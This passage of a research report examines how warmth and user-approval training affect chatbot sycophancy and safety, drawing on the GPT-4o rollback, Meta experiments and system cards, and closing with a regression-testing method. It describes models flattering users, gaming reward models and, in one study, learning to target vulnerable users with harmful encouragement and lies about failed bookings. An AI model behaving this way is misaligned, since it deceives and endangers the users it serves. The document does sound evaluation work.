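The tests may also have missed situations in which a warm model would comply with harmful requests, because Ibrahim and colleagues added sadness and false beliefs only to factual questions and not to those requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) shows why that could matter. Wang, Zou and Wu trained three Qwen3.5 base models on a mixture of sycophantic answers and ordinary instructions. They then tested the models on 296 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence of praise, trust, dependence or disappointment that urged the model to comply.

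A technique that made the models learn less sycophancy cut the largest model's rate of sycophantic answers by 53.5 points but raised its refusals of plain requests by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points, and refusals of plain requests also fell, by 7.1 points. Under pressure, by contrast, selected versions that had learned less sycophancy recovered more than half of the refusals lost to sycophantic training in each of the three models. Those losses had been 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points.

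These were base models trained on openly sycophantic answers, some of which may have gone along with harmful requests, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about warm chat models. The experiment does show that training can greatly change how well a model resists a pleading or flattering user while barely changing its refusals of plain requests. A warm model that passes AdvBench could still have that weakness, and users who treat the model as a friend are the most likely to expose it.

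## Training on user approval

A developer who fine-tunes a model for warmth decides what a warm answer looks like, whereas approval training rewards whatever answers users favor with their clicks and emoji. Users may like an answer because it is correct, kind or flattering.

### How a new reward tips the balance

A developer with several reward signals has to combine them somehow, and the simplest way is a weighted sum:

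total reward = w₁ × quality + w₂ × approval

Suppose, in an invented example, that a user asks about a weak business plan and the model could give either of two answers.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total if w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 | Total if w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.40 |

The flattering answer wins when 0.5w₁ + 0.9w₂ > 0.9w₁ + 0.4w₂, which simplifies to w₂ > 0.8w₁. Moving the weights across this threshold changes which answer wins, but the quality scores stay the same.

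A weak quality signal has the same effect as a low weight on quality. If the grader's scores reflect only half the difference in quality, at 0.9 and 0.7, the flattering answer gets the higher total score once w₂ exceeds 0.4w₁.

Below the tipping point, training still favours candour, but adding approval weakens the effect. Under the KL-penalised formula for fine-tuning, with w₁ = 1 and β = 0.1, training on quality alone multiplies the odds of the candid answer by e⁴, or about 55. Adding approval at a weight of 0.5 reduces that factor to e¹·⁵, or about 4.5.

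Past the tipping point, harder optimisation makes flattery more common. A common method draws N answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the problem, measures optimisation pressure by N. If one in five of the model's answers is flattering and flattering answers earn higher rewards, the best of four answers is flattering 59% of the time, and the best of 16 is flattering 97% of the time.

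### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wanted its April 2025 update to make GPT-4o's default personality "more intuitive and effective", according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

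In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the example's terms, w₂ had grown too large relative to w₁. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

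The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks, and results from automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, but a model can refuse malicious requests and still flatter other users. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models' tendency to mirror users, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

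OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence that the new reward used. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test, so the result gave little independent reassurance.

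The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off. The company says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, which would help only with flattery that users eventually tire of.

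### What reporters learned about the engagement measures

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details that OpenAI's own account leaves out. Based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, it reports that the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Four employees said that the version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B testing partly because users were more likely to return to it daily.

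The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team did this before the launch, as the article implies, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a passage of the article saying that early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method because users liked the results, despite warnings from some staff. In the copy that Low (2025) posted, a person who worked on the model called the effect on daily users a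 "'wow' bump". These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, but they agree that user approval influenced both the training and the choice of what to release.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. These cases do not establish that approval training caused the crises. In August OpenAI made the less validating GPT-5 its default, and some users said they felt they had lost a friend. Shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people.

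### Changing only the weight on approval

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear from the GPT-4o episode how much damage the approval signal did. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on approval and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

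The researchers measured approval by the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They trained a smaller model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as the reward. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No approval reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
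|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues suggest that giving more weight to approval in training leaves less for the other goals. The steady fall in helpfulness fits this explanation. The safety result is less clear. Violations rose by 1.4 points at the lower weight but no further when the weight tripled, and chance alone would often produce a gap that size on a test of 1,000 prompts.

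Training on user approval could plausibly reduce safety, however, because people rarely send a heart to a model that has just refused their request. The approval model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Removing such examples from the approval model's training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. A developer who added an approval reward without a safety reward might see a larger loss of safety.

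The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often send a heart as a conversation ends, so the version with the highest weight on approval began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every reply. OpenAI's HH had the opposite fault and tried to prolong conversations. The bad habit a model learns may therefore depend on which reaction the developer rewards.

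This experiment did not measure whether the model corrected mistaken users. The approval model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so its reward could not be expected to protect accuracy.

### Why people approve of bad advice

Training on user approval produces flattery only if people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 participants.

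In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes, each adapted from a Reddit post whose poster other users had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or disagreed with it. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The table compares participants who got the sycophantic version with those who did not.

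| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants still rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. In the live chat, the quality gap was only 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. But approval training uses a very large number of ratings, so even a small gap could steadily push a model toward flattery if it is consistent.

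The study compared endorsement with disapproval and included no balanced reply. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. The results therefore show that people prefer validation to criticism, but not that they would prefer it to a tactful answer that presents both sides.

Whether the reply endorsed participants' behaviour affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. A warm tone made no significant difference to either when the content stayed the same. A cooler style would therefore not protect users from a model that still endorses their behaviour.

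The researchers also tested 11 widely used models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The study did not examine how developers had trained these models, so it does not show how much of this came from approval rewards. It also covered only short exchanges. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who was not involved in the study, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

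### Learning whom to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how far a reward for user approval could push a model (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on simulated users' reactions. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, a second model rated its replies as the user would, and training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

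| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

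The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, including a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background notes, encouraged their habits, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The notes described these users as gullible or dependent, but the result did not depend on a clue that obvious.

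This is hard to detect with ordinary tests. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with these users, and a standard benchmark might include none. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% such users scored no worse than the original.

Two safeguards had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding general safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when that data made up 75% of the training mix. The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

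When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Someone checking that reasoning for bad intent could easily miss the problem.

The main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. The researchers also describe the risky-choice setting as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when feedback is exploitable, but not how common such feedback is. GPT-4o's later behaviour supports the basic prediction about flattery, though OpenAI's account describes flattery in general, not the targeting of particular users. The experiment at Meta used real reactions, gave approval a small weight and included a safety reward. It mainly produced cheerfulness and needless goodbyes, but its averages could have hidden harm to a small minority.

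### Companions trained for engagement

Companion apps have the strongest reason to train for engagement, because conversation is their product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models, starting from Llama 3.1, that Meta built for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased how often people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and how much they used them, by up to 19.4%.

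Meta's main reward came from a model that learned from trained annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. Users' own reactions, such as clicks, were too noisy for reinforcement learning. Meta used just two of them, a thumbs-up and whether the user kept chatting within ten minutes, and only to help select examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Version 12 still failed: people used the characters 2.9% less in the live test. On prompts from real users, the reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. The model had learned to get high scores from the reward model rather than write replies people liked, partly by using far more emoji. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. A live test can catch this kind of failure because users get bored or annoyed, but it would not catch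 flattery that users enjoy.

The safety evidence is harder to interpret. Meta mixed safety data into the training, filtered out unsafe prompts and replies, and tested each version with simulated attacks before release. Over the 15 versions, false refusals on real users' prompts fell from more than 20% to less than 5%, and preachy replies became less common. But the measures Nie and colleagues list for tracking replies do not include how often the models answered harmful requests, so we cannot tell from these figures whether engagement training made the characters less safe.

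### What approval data is good for

Defenders of approval training can fairly reply that users notice faults that developers miss. For example, Meta's characters often answered in English when people wrote to them in Hindi. The team was able to fix this without sacrificing honesty for popularity. It collected failures from live conversations and trained on corrected examples, which cut the error rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%.

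Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a new user's reactions that were hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of that user still being active in the second week. A similar increase in thumbs-down reactions was associated with 7% lower odds. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the changes in heart reactions predicted by the approval model had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. Approval and helpfulness also generally rose together. But people may return to a flattering chatbot as well as a useful one, and an approval model can predict hearts accurately even if hearts are a poor measure of quality.

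Higher approval can also reflect a real improvement in manner. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* that warmth and agreement are not sycophantic in themselves. They define a reply as sycophantic only if the user signals a belief or wish, the model moves towards it, and this makes the reply less truthful or less likely to question the user. A thumbs-up does not show whether a kind reply was accurate or misleading.

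Complaints are no more reliable unless someone investigates them. In the simulated booking conversations, users disliked hearing that a booking had failed, so the model learned to lie. A person reading the same complaints would have fixed the booking tool. It is therefore safer for developers to use approval data to decide what to investigate than to use it as a reward.

Developers who do use approval as a reward don't have to add it to the other rewards. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding approval only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, though they did not test this. In the business-plan example, a minimum quality score of 0.8 would rule out the flattering answer however large w₂ became. But a grader that gave the flattering answer 0.85 would let it through.

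## What developers' own scores show between versions

Most of the experiments so far used small models that researchers retrained for the purpose. Developers also publish safety scores for the chatbots people use, in system cards or model cards. Some of these cards compare the previous version of a chatbot with a release promoted for its personality or conversation. These comparisons are uncontrolled, because a company usually changes much more than the model's manner between versions. The company also runs and grades the tests itself.

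### Grok 4.1

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the release announcement. Nobody can check a personality against an answer key, so xAI had other AI models judge the responses and used their judgments as the reward. When a user wrote that they missed their cat so much it hurt, the previous Grok replied with a few lines of standard sympathy. Grok 4.1 wrote about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep and ended with a heart.

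Before launching Grok 4.1, xAI gave early builds to a growing share of users for two weeks without telling them. The new model won 64.78% of blind comparisons. But it scored worse than Grok 4 on both tests of honesty in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Dishonesty rate | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

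The Thinking version reasons before it answers, as Grok 4 does, so it is the fairer comparison. In the sycophancy test, the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, such as nitrogen for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate. Grok 4.1 Thinking went along with these suggestions almost three times as often as Grok 4. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models had the same weakness when users stated a false belief.

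xAI measured dishonesty with MASK, the test of honesty under pressure that Shi and colleagues also used. xAI's version of the test has 1,000 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2.2 percentage points. The Thinking version's six-point rise is therefore probably real, while the Non-Thinking version's three-point rise could be due to chance.

A loss of knowledge does not seem to explain why Grok 4.1 gave in more often. The Thinking version scored the same as Grok 4 on multiple-choice questions about biology (0.87) and slightly higher on chemistry. xAI also reported that the Non-Thinking version made fewer factual errors on ordinary requests for information, although it compared that version with Grok 4 Fast rather than Grok 4.

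In the card's text, xAI writes that training the model to be honest made it lie less, and that training it to be less sycophantic reduced sycophancy. Both claims could be true of Grok 4.1 compared with the same model without that training, but xAI published no such comparison. If they are true, something else in the update increased sycophancy by more than the training reduced it. The work on personality is an obvious candidate, especially because it used AI models as judges, and they may have favoured agreeable answers.

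Readers can't tell from the Grok 4.1 model card whether refusals changed. Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests in its Thinking version and 5% in its Non-Thinking version. While testing it, xAI found that its earlier cards had mistakenly covered only the English requests. The new figures cover six languages, and xAI says they are not directly comparable with the old ones.

### GPT-5.1 Instant

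OpenAI's default chat model went through three versions in the second half of 2025. The first was the August version of GPT-5 Instant. On 3 October OpenAI replaced it with a version it had developed with more than 170 mental health experts to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational and better at following instructions, followed in November.

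The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Each is the share of responses that did not violate OpenAI's policies, in conversations OpenAI chose because they were difficult.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
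| Sexual content | 0.782 | 0.951 | 0.917 |
| Harassment | 0.683 | 0.745 | 0.836 |
| Hate | 0.740 | 0.806 | 0.897 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.683 | 0.850 | 0.976 |

GPT-5.1 Instant failed about twice as often as the October version on mental health (11.7% against 5.6%) and about four times as often on emotional reliance (5.5% against 1.4%). But its failure rate on jailbreaks fell from 15.0% to 2.4%, so a tester who looked only at jailbreaks would have concluded that it was much safer.

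The choice of baseline matters just as much. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August version on every test in the table, so the regression appears only in comparison with the October version. The October version also set an unusually high standard on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI created the tests for both when it launched that version, using cases that its existing models had handled badly, and a model tuned to fix those problems should do especially well on these tests. Some of the later drop may have come from OpenAI turning to other goals, regardless of the new model's tone.

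OpenAI also checked replies to real users during an A/B test. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better than the October version on mental health, worse on emotional reliance and about the same on self-harm, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in all three results. Bad replies are rare, and the trials were relatively small. If one in 10,000 of the old model's replies were bad and each group of users received 100,000 replies, the old model would produce about 10 bad replies and a new model that was 50% worse would produce about 15. The standard error of that difference is √(10 + 15), or 5, which is as large as the difference itself, so the test could easily miss the change.

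The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. OpenAI's prepared conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, so they are close to a worst case. A model could score worse on them even if it had improved in ordinary use.

### GPT-5.3 Instant and fewer caveats

OpenAI focused more on directness than warmth in GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026). It cut needless refusals, toned down "overly defensive or moralizing preambles" and wanted the model to make fewer assumptions about users' emotions. When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the old model began by assuring them that they were not broken, while the new one addressed the question immediately.

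These aims are reasonable, but they affect the part of an answer where refusals occur. If safety depends heavily on the first few words, as Qi and colleagues argue, teaching a model to skip its cautious openings could weaken some refusals it should keep. Wang, Hu and colleagues also found that training a model to answer harmless requests it had refused could lead it to answer harmful ones too. OpenAI does not say how it trained the change, so these are only possible explanations.

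OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant in March, and new scores for both in May in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The table shows the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 in each card.

| Test (higher is better) | March card | May card |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.926 → 0.866 | 0.940 → 0.857 |
| Self-harm | 0.923 → 0.895 | 0.936 → 0.884 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.920 → 0.911 | 0.976 → 0.924 |
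| Violent wrongdoing | 0.965 → 0.926 | 0.959 → 0.925 |
| Graphic violence | 0.852 → 0.781 | 0.766 → 0.867 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.832 → 0.921 | 0.947 → 0.927 |
| Mental health, simulated conversations | 1.000 → 0.985 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 0.952 → 0.992 | 0.992 → 0.995 |

In March, OpenAI acknowledged regressions on sexual content and self-harm, and said the drops on graphic violence and violent wrongdoing had low statistical significance. The sexual content and self-harm drops reappeared in May. The drop on graphic violence became a gain of ten points, although OpenAI says it changed only the test's name, to "gore". The drop on violent wrongdoing was almost the same size in both months, so it may be real.

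The improvements from March also did not last. The nine-point gain on non-violent wrongdoing became a two-point loss, and the gain on emotional reliance almost disappeared.

OpenAI said in March that GPT-5.3 Instant scored above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant on average. This is true of a plain average of all 11 published scores, which is 0.921 for GPT-5.3, 0.899 for GPT-5.1 and 0.927 for GPT-5.2. Without the three tests that use simulated conversations, GPT-5.3 scores lowest, at 0.905, compared with 0.909 for GPT-5.1 and 0.916 for GPT-5.2. The differences are small, but gains elsewhere can offset a six-point drop on sexual content so that it doesn't show in the average.

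OpenAI relies partly on separate safeguards in ChatGPT against sexual content, so people using the app may see less of it than the score implies. Its tests for self-harm with real users were reassuring but, as with GPT-5.1 Instant, may have been too small to detect a modest change in something rare.

Other results were mixed, so the model had not simply become careless. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT-5.3 Instant was four points better at expressing uncertainty when the answer was uncertain, and also better at asking for important missing information. But it was 10.1 points worse at judging when to ask for more context before referring someone to emergency care. In a separate test on medicine, law and finance, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant made 19.7% fewer factual errors than earlier models when working without the web.

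### The GPT-5.5 updates

In its May 2026 launch post for GPT-5.5 Instant, quoted by ForkLog (2026), OpenAI promised answers in "a warmer, more natural tone". This time OpenAI marked which changes from the previous model were statistically significant. The only two significant changes were declines in safety scores, from 0.867 to 0.703 for graphic violence and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. The score for emotional reliance fell from 0.995 to 0.963, but not significantly. Resistance to jailbreaks also fell, although OpenAI was still revising that test and called the results "directional rather than definitive".

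The later updates are better evidence against a fixed trade-off between personality and safety. OpenAI updated the model again later in May. The release notes, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, describe the new version as "more natural in everyday conversations", with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. According to the changelog in Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026), a June update was meant to make the model better at working out what users wanted and keeping track of long conversations, and to make the format of its answers less formulaic.

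OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August models, compares all these versions on the same tests.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
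| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| Mental health, simulated conversations | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |

The May update scored higher than the launch version on nine of the card's 11 tests of disallowed content and simulated conversations. It tied on one and scored lower only on mental health, by 1.5 points. The June update also scored higher than the launch version on nine. Both updates changed the style of the model's answers, and OpenAI measured almost no loss of safety in either compared with the launch version.

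This shows that a developer can make a chat model more natural and recover lost safety within weeks. The changes in style may themselves have weakened safety, and OpenAI may have added safety training that more than made up for it.

Some of those improved scores fell in August, when a version of GPT-5.6 Sol made for everyday chats replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users. Safety scores for sexual content, graphic violence and self-harm in simulated conversations were all significantly lower than for the June update. OpenAI again saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm to real users. The new model also made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts, so accuracy and safety scores again moved in opposite directions.

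Sexual content scores fell more consistently than those on any other test, dropping by roughly three to eight points each with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has separate safeguards for this category, which may make it more willing to release a model that refuses these requests less reliably.

The other pattern is in emotional reliance, the score that warmth seems most likely to lower. It fell by two to four points with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with GPT-5.3, which OpenAI had made less emotionally presumptuous. This is consistent with warmer models encouraging attachment. However, the GPT-5.5 drop was not statistically significant, OpenAI did not count the GPT-5.6 drop as a regression, and the score rose again with the May and June updates, which were not meant to make the model colder.

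A model can lecture people less without becoming less safe. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and added fewer judgmental caveats, while responding more safely to harmful requests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports equal or better results across its safety tests. But Astra was a much more capable model with new safety training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how adjusting an existing model's style affects safety.

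### Why a drop does not identify its cause

A change in score between two releases combines several effects:

new score − old score = effect of personality training + effect of other changes + changes in the test + chance

The scores in a system card reflect the combined effect of all the changes between versions. GPT-5.1 Instant gained the ability to decide when to reason before answering, along with its conversational tone. GPT-5.3 Instant used web results differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model made more use of what people had told it in earlier chats. Any of these changes could affect how a model responds to a distressed user. OpenAI attributed the GPT-4o episode to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

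The tests change too. In October 2025, OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5 Instant a score of 0.507 for emotional reliance, then gave the same version 0.688 sixteen days later. That 18-point difference is more than four times the drop between the October version and GPT-5.1 Instant. Anyone comparing scores from different cards could find a false regression, or miss a real one, just because the test had changed. OpenAI warns against such comparisons because its policies, graders and test data all change over time. Its October 2026 card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, includes a new test called MentalHealthBench.

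A model's name may not identify a fixed version. OpenAI scores older models in their latest form, which may differ from the one it launched. GPT-5.3 Instant's answers on HealthBench averaged 2,140 characters in March and 1,724 in May, while GPT-5.2 Instant's grew slightly, from 2,101 to 2,145. OpenAI had updated HealthBench in the meantime, but it is not obvious why that would shorten only one model's answers. OpenAI may have changed GPT-5.3 Instant after launch, which could also explain some of the differences between the March and May scores.

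Within a single card, a drop that is large, statistically significant and repeated later is good evidence that the product got worse on that test. The drop on sexual content from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 comes closest to this. xAI's sycophancy figures are credible because a company has little to gain from publishing a result that makes its new model look worse. The cause of a regression may not matter much to someone deciding whether to switch models.

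Developers who want to prevent another decline in safety need to know what caused the last one, and they can find the cause much more easily than outsiders can. OpenAI tests many small training changes separately before combining them, and xAI reports the effect of its honesty training, so both companies probably have scores for versions that differ in only one respect. If they published the scores from just before and just after personality training, outsiders would learn far more than they would from another comparison of finished products.

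## How to test a retuned model

A developer can keep the old version of its model, retune a copy, and run the same tests on both. Engineers call this a regression test.

### The procedure

The first four steps come before anyone sees a score.

1. Keep an exact copy of the old version as the baseline.
2. Choose the test prompts and sort them into categories, such as jailbreaks or self-harm.
3. Fix the system prompt, the grader and the settings that control randomness and reasoning.
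4. Write down the largest acceptable loss of safety in each category.
5. Run both versions on the same prompts at the same time.
6. Compare the two versions' answers prompt by prompt, and calculate the loss in each category with its margin of error.
7. Release the new version only if the evidence shows that every loss is within its limit. Otherwise, keep the old one.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) set out much the same procedure in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*.

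The old version is worth running again even if it already has scores, because scores go out of date, as OpenAI's changing emotional reliance scores for GPT-5 Instant showed. Hardware can also affect scores. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about three points between servers.

The reasoning setting can matter much more. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful. He then tested whether it would seek more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave the safe answer only 1.2 points less often than a version trained on correct advice, a gap that chance could explain. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. If users or business customers can turn reasoning off, a developer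 needs to test the model both ways.

It also helps to run the old version twice and compare the results. Kaplan ran every model twice on each prompt, and the two runs typically differed by about three points on the questions about resources, although nothing had changed. A developer who skips this check could mistake a gap of that size for an effect of retuning.

### Which tests catch which failures

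| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | A broad loss of refusals | Losses that appear only under pressure |
| Jailbreaks | Refusals that give way to disguises or role-play | New kinds of attack |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Over-refusal | Any loss of safety |
| Factual questions with a false belief added | Sycophancy about facts | Flattery about the user's own conduct |
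| Questions and harmful requests with sadness, praise or pleading added | Answers that change with the user's emotions | Effects that build up over time |
| Long simulated conversations | Emotional reliance and gradual loss of caution | Problems the simulated user never provokes |

Some benchmarks combine these tests. XSTest, which Al Hasan and Biswas used in their audit, pairs harmless requests with harmful ones of similar structure, so it can show whether a model has become better at telling the two apart or just more compliant.

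Long conversations need a different test design. In a fixed test, the earlier turns are the same for every model, and the grader judges only the final reply. In a dynamic test, a second model plays the user and responds to what the tested model writes. OpenAI introduced dynamic tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with GPT-5.3 Instant, and it grades every reply. This can reveal a model that starts well but gradually gives in. However, conversations with two versions of a model soon diverge, so a tester can pair them only by starting scenario. Fifty replies from one conversation are also much weaker evidence than fifty from separate conversations.

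### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the old version answers 2% of test prompts unsafely and the new one 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each version must answer about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. With these figures, n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per version.

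The prompts also have to be independent. Ten rewordings each of 114 requests make 1,140 prompts, but they carry much less information than 1,140 separate requests would, because a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.
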